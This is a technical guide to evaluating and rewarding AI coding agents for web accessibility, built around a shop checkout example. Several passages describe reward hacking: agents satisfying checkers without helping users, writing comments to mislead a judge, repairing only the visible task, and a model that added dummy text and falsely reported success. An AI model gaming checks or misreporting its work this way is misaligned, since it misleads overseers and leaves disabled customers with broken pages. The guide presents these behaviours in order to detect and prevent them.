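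An agent's failure is also hard to interpret. *InterA11y* cites work by Mohanbabu and colleagues, in which computer-use agents did much worse at everyday tasks when they had to use assistive technology. It also cites Santana and colleagues, who found that completing web tasks and judging accessibility are separate abilities, and that general-purpose agents are unreliable at judging accessibility.

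Ge and colleagues saw both problems when they adapted TaskAudit to the web. Of 516 task runs, the agent hit its step limit in 306 and made at least one recorded error in 367. Only 158 of the system's 276 reports were correct. In one false report, the screen reader read out the name of a ticket listing, and the system flagged the price as missing. The price came later in the listing, but the agent had stopped before reaching it. In another, pressing Tab correctly closed a list of car makes with "Jeep" selected, but the system reported that the focus had failed to move.

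Even a good agent produces a fair number of false failures when most tasks are possible. TaskAudit's agents completed 96% of tasks on screens without accessibility errors. At that rate, if ten of 100 tasks are impossible and the agent fails all ten, it will also fail about 4% of the other 90, so roughly a quarter of its 14 or so failures will be false.

A team can make the result more informative by limiting the agent to what a person has. It should send only key presses, receive one announcement at a time and have no access to the source code. Its step limit should be based on the number of key presses an experienced screen-reader user needs for the same task. The team should also run the agent on a version of the checkout that blind people have used successfully and on one they couldn't use. If it gets through both, its success on a new page is little evidence that blind people can use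 that page. Agents are still useful for finding possible barriers, because a person can replay the key presses and check whether each barrier is real.

### Planting faults to see what a test misses

Before relying on a clean result from any of these tests, a team should find out how often the test detects a fault that is certainly there. It can do so by planting some:

1. Take pages that people using assistive technology have already completed without trouble.
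2. Make copies with one fault each and record the change. Swap a button for a `div`, say, or remove a label, or leave the focus behind a dialog.
3. Confirm by hand that each fault creates a barrier. Removing a label does no harm if the field gets a good name from somewhere else.
4. Mix the faulty copies with untouched ones and run the test without revealing which is which.
5. Calculate the detection rate separately for each kind of fault, and the false alarm rate on the untouched pages.

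Calò and colleagues made 721 copies in this way, spread roughly evenly across six kinds of fault. Their three judges found 80%, 84% and 92% of the faults overall. They found 95% of the bad text alternatives but only 68% of the headings that didn't match the text below them, and one judge found 51% of those. A team that looked only at the overall rates would trust this test too much for headings. The researchers measured consistency but not false alarms, so a judge that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

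A detection rate tells the team how much a clean result is worth. If a share *p* of pages has the fault and the test detects it with probability *d*, and if there are no false alarms, the chance that a page with a clean result still has the fault is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose 40% of an agent's pages have a keyboard fault.

| Detection rate | Chance that a page with a clean result has the fault |
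|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% |

A test in the second row, which is about where InterA11y stands on keyboard faults, leaves one "clean" page in four with a barrier.

The number of planted faults matters too. A test that finds 20 out of 20 may still miss up to 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence. If it finds 60 out of 60, that limit drops to about 5%.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Calò and colleagues also asked four accessibility researchers to judge 324 elements, and the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed equally weakly with the record of planted faults, while the models agreed with it strongly. The models may have been better judges, or the faults may have followed patterns that a model detects easily but a person doesn't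 mind in context. For example, "Submit" is a fair label on a page with a single form. One way to get more natural faults is to search the project's history for barriers that customers reported and developers fixed, then reintroduce them.

### Which screen readers and browsers to use

Screen readers differ in what they announce, so a team has to decide which ones to test with. The best recent guide is WebAIM's survey of July and August 2026, which drew 1,780 valid responses. Respondents named these as their main combinations on a desktop or laptop computer:

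| Screen reader and browser | Respondents |
|---|---|
| JAWS with Chrome | 31.2% |
| NVDA with Chrome | 17.3% |
| JAWS with Edge | 17.0% |
| NVDA with Firefox | 9.1% |
| NVDA with Edge | 5.4% |
| JAWS with Firefox | 5.0% |
| VoiceOver with Safari | 4.3% |

JAWS, a commercial product, and NVDA, which is free, both run on Windows. Chrome and Edge share most of their code, so a team that can test only three combinations would learn little from testing JAWS with both. A better set would be JAWS with Chrome, NVDA with Firefox, and VoiceOver on an iPhone. Nearly 92% of respondents use a screen reader on a mobile device, and 73.3% of those who named a main mobile platform chose Apple's.

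That choice suits North America, where 72.5% of respondents mainly use JAWS and 15.6% NVDA. The figures are 17% and 77.4% in Asia, and 13.6% and 83% in Africa and the Middle East. Android is also far more common in these regions than in North America. More than half of the survey's respondents live in North America and WebAIM didn't control the sample, so the overall percentages are a poor guide for a shop that sells mostly elsewhere.

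Developers with Macs are likely to test with VoiceOver because it's already installed. It is the main desktop screen reader for 21.7% of survey respondents without disabilities but only 5.7% of those with disabilities. Britain's government auditors have a related gap, because they use NVDA and VoiceOver in their detailed audits of websites but JAWS only to verify specific complaints.

### Which pages to test

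No team can have people test every page of a large online shop. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (July 2026) sets out how to choose a sample. First, the evaluator and the client agree on what the site includes, which level of WCAG it should meet, and which browsers and assistive technologies it must work with. They can't leave out an awkward part, such as another company's payment form.

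The evaluator then picks pages that cover the common views, the essential functions, and every type of content and technology on the site, and adds a random selection a tenth as large. If any of these pages belongs to a process, the evaluator includes the whole process. For the shop, that means every step from the basket to the confirmation, plus important side routes such as adding a new delivery address.

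The random pages are a check on whether the evaluator chose a broad enough sample. If they contain a kind of content or fault that the chosen pages didn't, the evaluator extends the sample. This check is weak for small samples. An evaluator who chooses 20 pages adds only two random ones, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of them has a fault found on 10% of the site's other pages. The chance rises to 57% with 80 chosen pages and eight random ones.

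W3C suggests replacing about half of the sampled pages in repeat evaluations. This also makes sense with coding agents, because a page that an agent has repaired after an audit is weak evidence of how accessible the rest of the site is.

### How thorough the audit should be

Britain's Government Digital Service monitors accessibility with simplified audits, which consist of an automated scan and a few manual tests on a small number of pages, and detailed audits, which cover nearly all of WCAG and include testing with screen readers. Comparing the two gives an idea of what a quick audit leaves out.

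| | Simplified | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Sites audited, 2022 to 2024 | 1,151 | 52 |
| WCAG 2.2 criteria tested by hand or tool, as appropriate | 17 of 55 | 54 of 55 |
| Criteria tested only by automated tool | 14 | 0 |
| Criteria not actively tested | 23 | 0 |
| Average issues per site | 23 | 53 |
| Sites with no issues found | 10 | 0 |

(The law exempts the remaining criterion, on captions for live video. The criteria counts include those added in October 2024, just after the audits in the table.)

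Detailed audits found more than twice as many issues per site as simplified ones, but they covered more pages and mostly larger organisations, so the method accounts for only part of the difference. The list of criteria that simplified audits don't test is better evidence of what they miss. In a simplified audit, the auditor would find the problem with the shop's Pay `div` as soon as they pressed Tab. They wouldn't deliberately check for fields whose only label is a placeholder, error messages that don't identify the mistake, or updates that a screen reader fails to announce.

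Waiting for complaints is no substitute for testing. Auditors found 29,787 issues on public-sector sites and apps over a period in which the public body that handles discrimination complaints referred 12 cases to them.

### How many people to test with

In both kinds of British audit, the auditors do the testing. W3C's methodology "strongly" recommends, but doesn't require, involving disabled testers who aren't evaluators. These testers find problems that experts with a checklist miss. Zhong and colleagues' TaskAudit paper cites a study by Mateus and colleagues in which users met 36 types of accessibility problem, 22 of which WCAG 2.1 covered.

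Suppose a barrier stops or delays a share *p* of screen-reader users. The chance that *n* testers all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

so three testers, each with a 30% chance of meeting it, will miss it 0.7³ = 34% of the time.

| Chance that one tester meets the barrier | Missed by 3 testers | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Testers needed to find it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
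| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

A real page may have several such barriers. If it has ten, each with a 30% chance of affecting any one tester, three testers will find between six and seven on average, and the chance that they find all ten is less than 2%.

A failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a success. If one blind tester can't pay because the button never receives focus, the shop has found a barrier and doesn't need a second tester to confirm it. But if three out of three testers manage to pay, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, again at 95% confidence. It usually makes sense to test with three people, fix the barriers they find, and then test with three others. The second group can find barriers that the first group couldn't reach, such as a fault on the confirmation page that nobody could see until the payment step was fixed.

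The formula assumes that the testers are independent, which may not be true if they are chosen carelessly. Suppose the 30% who encounter the barrier are exactly the customers who use VoiceOver on a phone. A test with only JAWS users will then always miss it, whether there are three of them or 30.

### Differences between users, and what testing asks of them

Screen-reader users are a varied group. On the same AI-built meal planner, one of Huq and colleagues' blind testers found twice as many issues as another. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed 16 blind and low-vision programmers as they used an AI coding assistant for two weeks, and found that they wanted quite different accessibility features.

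Some of this variety comes from experience. In WebAIM's survey, 72.1% of advanced users look for information on a long page by moving through its headings, compared with 41.4% of beginners. Beginners are 2.7 times as likely as advanced users to use the browser's search. Badly structured headings would therefore trouble an expert more than a beginner, who would have more difficulty with anything that requires a little-known key command. In the survey, 3.4% of respondents called themselves beginners, and a team that recruits through professional networks will probably find an even smaller share.

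Testers now also differ in how they use AI. Four in ten respondents commonly use it for guidance on online tasks. A tester who asks an assistant how to get past the Pay button may finish the purchase even though the barrier remains for other customers, so the session notes should record what help each person used.

A panel of blind people can also leave out many users with different needs. About 18% of the survey's respondents have low vision, and 6.5% are both blind and deaf or hard of hearing, so speech may be little use to them. The shop has to recruit separately for people who use voice control or only a keyboard. If it can afford six testers, six from two or three groups will usually find more kinds of barrier than six with the same set-up, though the shop will learn less about how common any one barrier is.

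W3C's methodology doesn't cover pay. Testers supply expertise that the team lacks, so a shop should pay them a specialist's rate for the whole session and any setup time. A fixed fee avoids two incentives that can distort the results. Paying for each fault found rewards people for reporting trivial faults or splitting one fault into several, and paying only for a completed purchase encourages them to struggle through a barrier that would make an ordinary customer leave.

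The team should also avoid making unnecessary demands on testers. They should be able to use their own computer with their own settings, from home if they prefer, and pay with a test card. The sign-up form, the consent form and the video call need to work with a screen reader, or the team will exclude the people it most needs to hear from. Testers should also be free to stop. If someone has spent ten minutes looking for the Pay button, the team has already learned that it is too hard to find.

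## Turning the tests into a reward and an acceptance rule

A reward has to rank an agent's attempts so that training can favour the better ones, while an acceptance rule only has to decide whether one piece of work can go live. The same tests can serve both, but a design that works well for one can fail for the other. The clearest worked example of an accessibility reward is A11yn (pronounced "align"), which Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A11YN*.

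### The A11yn reward

Axe-core sorts the violations it finds into four levels of severity. Under A11yn, a page starts with 2.0 points and loses some for every element in violation:

reward = 2.0 − (0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical)

If the result is negative, the reward is zero. Yoon and colleagues say that the scale of the weights is arbitrary.

| Page | Points lost | Reward |
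|---|---|---|
| Three serious and two moderate violations | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Seven serious violations | 2.1 | 0 |
| Seventy serious violations | 21 | 0 |
| Almost empty, with nothing for axe-core to report | 0 | 2.0 |
| The original checkout, if its scan is clean | 0 | 2.0 |
| The checkout with a native Pay button and real labels, but one pale caption | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The last two rows repeat the problem with clean scans. The page that shuts out keyboard users beats the page that lets them pay.

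The floor at zero also limits what the model can learn. For each request, the model writes six pages, and training compares each page's reward with the average of the six. If all six score zero, training can't favour any of them, even if one has seven serious violations and another has seventy. This probably happened quite often early in training, since the untrained model's average page lost about 1.8 of its 2.0 points on the test requests.

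The penalty counts violations regardless of page size, so it also favours short pages. If one element in 20 has a serious violation, a page of 40 elements scores 1.4 and a page of 140 scores zero. The reward doesn't depend on whether the page contains what the user asked for. The only restraint on leaving content out is a small penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing.

### How much of A11yn's improvement is real?

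Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,800 requests for web pages. They then tested it on 300 other requests based on real sites.

| Over 300 pages | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Critical violations | 40 | 24 |
| Serious violations | 978 | 481 |
| Moderate violations | 1,149 | 231 |
| Weighted violations | 5,392 | 1,918 |
| Inaccessibility rate (weighted violations per element) | 0.38 | 0.15 |
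| Appearance score, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The weighted total counts a minor violation once, a moderate one twice, a serious one three times and a critical one four times. It is therefore ten times the penalty used in training, and axe-core supplied the counts for both. Using new requests shows that the model didn't just memorise good answers to the old ones. It can't show whether the model learned habits that satisfy axe-core without helping anyone, because those habits would work equally well on new requests. (The severity counts after training actually add up to 2,001, not 1,918, but the difference barely changes the result.)

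Shorter pages explain little of the model's improvement. The paper doesn't give page sizes, but dividing the weighted total by the inaccessibility rate gives about 14,200 elements before training and 12,800 after. Because the paper's figures are rounded, the actual drop could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. At the old rate of violations, the shorter pages would have lowered the weighted total to about 4,860, which accounts for only 15% of its actual fall. The element count doesn't show which elements disappeared, though, so a model that dropped form fields and added paragraphs could have the same count.

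Four rules account for most of the improvement.

| What axe-core reported | Before | After | Share of the fall in weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content outside any landmark | 894 | 143 | 43% |
| No single main landmark | 164 | 17 | 8% |
| Low text contrast | 702 | 418 | 25% |
| Links without a name | 129 | 47 | 7% |

Landmarks are regions of a page, such as the navigation or the main content, that a screen-reader user can jump to directly. They help when they divide the page sensibly, but a model can satisfy both landmark rules by wrapping the whole page in one `main` element. A user who jumps to that landmark lands at the top of the page and skips nothing. Axe-core also classes both rules as best practice, so breaking them doesn't by itself fail WCAG. The landmark gains are therefore harder to trust than the gains in contrast and link names. They make up about half of the improvement,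 and Yoon and colleagues don't report how the trained model used landmarks, so they could reflect anything from real help with navigation to one extra tag per page.

GPT-4.1 scored the pages' appearance based on how well they displayed, whether the content was relevant, and whether the layout looked harmonious and modern. The score stayed at 3.6, which is reasonable evidence that the model didn't start writing nearly empty pages. It doesn't show whether the buttons worked, and no screen-reader user tried the pages.

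A second checker would have improved the study with little extra work. Suh, Malek and colleagues scored FeedA11y with a checker that hadn't guided its repairs, and the size of its advantage depended on which checker they used for scoring. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, where FeedA11y worked from the same untrained model, it reached an inaccessibility rate of 0.21. By the same division, its pages seem to have had about 17,000 elements, a fifth more than the untrained model's. An agent can halve the rate by adding enough harmless elements to double the total, so a team should look at the violation count and the rate together.

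### Gates and multipliers

The simplest alternative to a penalty is a gate, which gives a page no reward unless it passes. A gate stops an agent from making up for an unusable form with an attractive layout. But it works as a training signal only when some attempts pass and others fail. If 2% of a model's pages have a clean scan, all six attempts at a request will fail 89% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. None of the 90 sites in Huq and colleagues' study would have passed. A gate also gives no reward for improving a page that already passes.

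*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a project that started with a gate and moved away from it. Its 4-billion-parameter model builds a small interface for a single task, such as changing a flight booking. The first reward was zero if the code failed to run or display, and otherwise a language model's rating of the interface. This reward didn't distinguish between kinds of technical failure, and it gave high scores to plausible interfaces whose controls couldn't submit what the user wanted.

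The researchers found these faults by auditing the reward. A simulated user operated a sample of the interfaces, and a program checked whether the right change reached the database. Claude Opus 5 then looked for interfaces that had scored well but failed, or scored badly but succeeded, and proposed changes to the scoring rules. Before accepting a change, the system rescored the same stored interfaces under the new rules, so any difference in scores had to come from the reward.

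After two rounds, the reward for an interface that displays properly was

0.20 + 0.80 × *Q* × *A*

where *Q* is the quality rating, from 0 to 1, and *A* is an accessibility multiplier, from 0.5 to 1. An interface with a quality of 0.80 and no accessibility penalty gets 0.84. Technical failures get between 0 and 0.10, depending on how far the code got. An interface gets 0.15 if the text version of its accessibility tree has fewer than 400 characters, which deals with the nearly empty page that A11yn's formula would reward.

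A multiplier lets training reward partial progress, but it also lets higher quality make up for inaccessibility. A perfect interface with every label defect gets 0.60, more than the 0.56 for one with flawless labels and a quality of 0.45. If the only defect is that no drop-down menu has a linked label, the perfect interface gets 0.90. An agent that could raise quality from 0.85 to 1 by leaving those labels out would therefore get a higher reward.

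The multiplier is also narrow, checking only whether labels are plain text and short, and whether drop-down menus have a linked label. It counts a label of more than five words as a defect, so an agent could learn to cut useful instructions. For example, "Card number without spaces or dashes" would lose points, although the extra words may save a customer from an error.

The audited reward improved the model, which completed 36.0% of the benchmark's tasks on average, up from 27.7% before reinforcement learning. Those figures measure what a simulated user achieved, so they don't show how much the multiplier helped disabled people. The auditing method would transfer well, however. A shop could collect a few hundred generated checkouts, test whether a customer can pay by keyboard on each, and look for pages that get a high reward but fail the keyboard test. The original checkout would be near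 the top of that list.

### A checker in the generation loop

A team can give a checker's report to the model while it works, instead of training on the checker's score. In *WebAccessVL*, the model receives a page's code, a screenshot and the checker's list of violations, and returns a corrected page. The checker then scans the new page, and if any violations remain, the model gets a second attempt.

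The best version reduced violations from 5.34 per page to 0.21. The second attempt mattered because the first sometimes created new faults. In some cases, the model tried to fix the contrast by changing both the text and its background, but made both dark. Only 11% to 19% of pages needed another pass, so the loop added little to the running cost.

The experiment used IBM's checker at every stage. The person who prepared the training examples used it to decide when a page was good enough, and it also supplied the reports, determined which pages needed another pass, and produced the final count. The paper reports that the model fixed 98.2% of violations affecting people who are blind or have low vision, but that is a percentage of the violations the checker flagged, not of all the barriers on the pages.

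As an independent check, the researchers had a separate model score how well each text alternative matched its picture, and the results were close to those for GPT-4o. This gives some protection against generic text alternatives, such as "product image" for each of six kettles. The researchers also asked 30 people which of three repaired pages best kept the original's content and style, without mentioning accessibility. Their own model got half of the 390 votes.

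More detailed feedback led to heavier editing. One model left 0.24 violations per page when it received the full list of them, compared with 0.44 when the feedback showed only whether there were any. But with the full list, it made almost four times as many changes to the page's structure. It is unclear how much the pages' appearance changed. The paper claims 90% structural accuracy, while its main table shows that about 2% of pages stayed visually close to the reference. Any structural change can break a feature, so a team using such a loop needs to rerun its functional tests.

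Wanscher and colleagues' loop rejects any edit that doesn't reduce the number of violations or that introduces a new type of violation. After a rejection, it restores the page and tries again, up to three times. This protects whatever the checks can detect, but it also blocks improvements they can't detect. The scan finds no violations in the original checkout, so replacing its Pay `div` with a native button wouldn't reduce the count, and the loop would restore the `div`. The rule needs a second way to justify an edit, such as a task that failed before and now succeeds.

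### A model as the judge

A model can be used to check for faults that are hard to define with a rule. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect 19 kinds of fault from a page's code and screenshots, including clickable `div` elements and form errors shown only by colour. They suggest using it to block bad pages, filter training data or supply a reward.

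They trained the judge on pages into which a larger model had inserted known faults. On 500 new pages, 94% of the faults it reported were real, and it found 76% of those present. Its F1, which combines these two rates, rose from 36% to 84%. F1 is a better measure here than accuracy. If a page has two of 14 possible faults, a judge that always answers "no fault" is right 86% of the time, but its F1 is zero.

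This judge might well detect the Pay `div`, since its F1 on faults of that kind was 92%. It wouldn't detect an imitation button that ignores the Enter key, because Mehta and colleagues left out keyboard and focus behaviour, which can't be verified from a static page. The larger model also produced the test's reference answers, and no person checked them.

Using a judge as a reward is riskier than using it for an occasional audit. During training, an agent makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever scores well, so it will tend to find the quarter of faults that the judge misses. It may also learn to write text that misleads the judge, such as a comment saying that a control is accessible. Mehta and colleagues saw similar behavior when they asked their larger model to insert faults. It often added a comment or dummy text that changed nothing for users, and reported success. Removing comments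 before the judge reads the code is a simple precaution, and people should regularly check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

### The lowest score among groups of users

A reward can also be the lowest result from running the same task in several ways. The next table shows different rewards applied to three pages. The gate requires a successful purchase by mouse and a clean scan. The multiplier reduces the result of the mouse test by 10% per violation, to no less than half. The last two rewards use the lowest result from purchases made by mouse, by keyboard and from the screen reader's output.

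| Reward | Original checkout | Repaired checkout, one pale caption | Nearly empty page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11yn's penalty | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lowest task result | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest task result with the multiplier | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first three rank the page that excludes people first. Only the task tests reverse that order, and adding the multiplier gives the agent a reason to fix the caption too.

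The lowest score ignores anyone whose way of using the page isn't on the list, such as a customer who magnifies the screen. It also stays the same if an agent makes the page worse for the best-served group, provided that group stays above the lowest. If 40% of keyboard purchases succeed, mouse purchases could fall from 100% to 45% without changing the reward. A team can prevent this by requiring that no group's result falls below its starting point. It can also give credit for each completed step, so that a page where the customer reaches the payment form scores higher than one where they can't open the basket. None of the studies described here has trained a model on this combined reward, so its side effects are unknown.

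Time and money limit which tests can go into a reward. A11yn's training run produced about 81,600 pages (6,800 requests, each used twice with six attempts each time). On one 16-core machine, the system in *When Interfaces Speak* displayed up to 259 small interfaces a minute, a speed at which displaying all those pages would take a little over five hours. If a scripted purchase by keyboard takes 20 seconds and 16 run at once, testing every page takes about 28 hours. InterA11y, which uses a strong model as its auditor, cost just under one cent for each criterion checked on each element. Checking all ten of its criteria on every element would therefore cost roughly $350,000 for the full run, or about $1,300 for 300 pages. Scripted tasks are fast enough to use as a reward, while the more expensive auditors are better kept for held-out samples.

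### An acceptance procedure

A gate's weakness as a reward doesn't matter at release, because the team then needs a yes or no. The following procedure assumes that the request to the agent specified that customers must be able to complete every task by keyboard and with a screen reader.

1. Divide the checks before work starts. The agent can use the functional tests, one automated checker and one keyboard task. A second checker and a different keyboard task stay out of its sight, and so do the settings for all of them.
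2. Run every check on the existing site. Two checkers rarely report the same number of violations, so a gap between them means little without a starting point.
3. Keep a repair only if it removes a violation or makes a failed task succeed, introduces no new type of violation, and breaks no functional test. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Run all the visible checks again after the last repair. In Huang and colleagues' ten-project test, about 573 violations remained after repair, and the repairs themselves had created 172 of them, or 30%.
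5. Run the held-out checks and compare the improvement on them with the improvement on the visible ones. If the team tells the agent which held-out cases failed, that check becomes a visible one and needs a replacement.
6. Ask people who use assistive technology to try the essential tasks. Add a few pages chosen at random and any page on which the checks disagree.
7. Publish what was tested, what is still wrong, and what nobody tested.

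The team should also set its thresholds before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager with a launch deadline may decide afterward that a result such as 11 out of 20 is good enough.

### One release decision

Suppose an agent has repaired the shop's site. The shop will release the new version only if all 40 functional tests pass, no group does worse than on the live site, the held-out keyboard task comes within 15 percentage points of the visible one, and every human tester can buy something. Violations that don't stop a task can wait, but each needs a named person to fix it by a set date.

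| Check | Visible to the agent? | Live site | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests passed, of 40 | Yes | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Elements in violation, axe-core | Yes | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| Purchases completed by keyboard, of 20 | Yes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Elements in violation, IBM's checker | No | 90 | 40 | 22 |
| Returns completed by keyboard, of 20 | From the second version on | 8 | 11 | 20 |
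| Address changes completed by keyboard, of 20 | No | 7 | Not run | 18 |

The first version gets perfect scores on the scan and on keyboard purchases, but it fails the acceptance rule in two ways. Three functional tests now fail because a repair to the discount banner broke the discount code field. Keyboard returns also succeed only 55% of the time, 45 points behind keyboard purchases. Both tasks had a 40% success rate on the live site, so the agent has mostly repaired the task it could see. The team can reject the version without knowing whether this was exploitation or neglect.

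The team undoes the repair to the banner, which brings back four contrast violations. It tells the agent that returns must work by keyboard too, and chooses address changes as the new held-out task. In the second version, address changes succeed in 18 of 20 attempts. The gap is now 10 points, which could easily be chance with so few attempts. A reviewer reads the 22 elements that IBM's checker still reports and finds none that prevents a task from being completed.

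A11yn's reward would be higher for the first version. If the four contrast violations are all on one page, that page's reward falls from 2.0 to 0.8, even though customers can use their discount codes again.

Six people then try to buy a kettle: two with screen readers, two with voice control and two with only a keyboard. Five succeed. One of the voice-control users says "click Express" and nothing happens, because the accessible name of that option is "Fast delivery". No automated check in the table caught this failure, and under the rule it blocks the release. The agent corrects the name, the team runs all the checks again, and both voice-control users complete a purchase. The shop releases the second version.

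Waiting also hurt customers who navigate by keyboard, because 12 of 20 keyboard purchases were failing on the live site. If returns had taken another month to fix, the shop could have released the new checkout separately, provided the old returns pages worked as well as before.

Two testers per group can easily miss a barrier, so the shop should limit what it claims in its release note. It can say that customers completed purchases with NVDA, with voice control and by keyboard alone, and that four pieces of text in the discount banner are still too pale, which it will fix by a stated date. It should add that nobody tested the site with JAWS, a braille display, a screen magnifier or a phone, and give an address where customers who can't complete a payment will reach a person.
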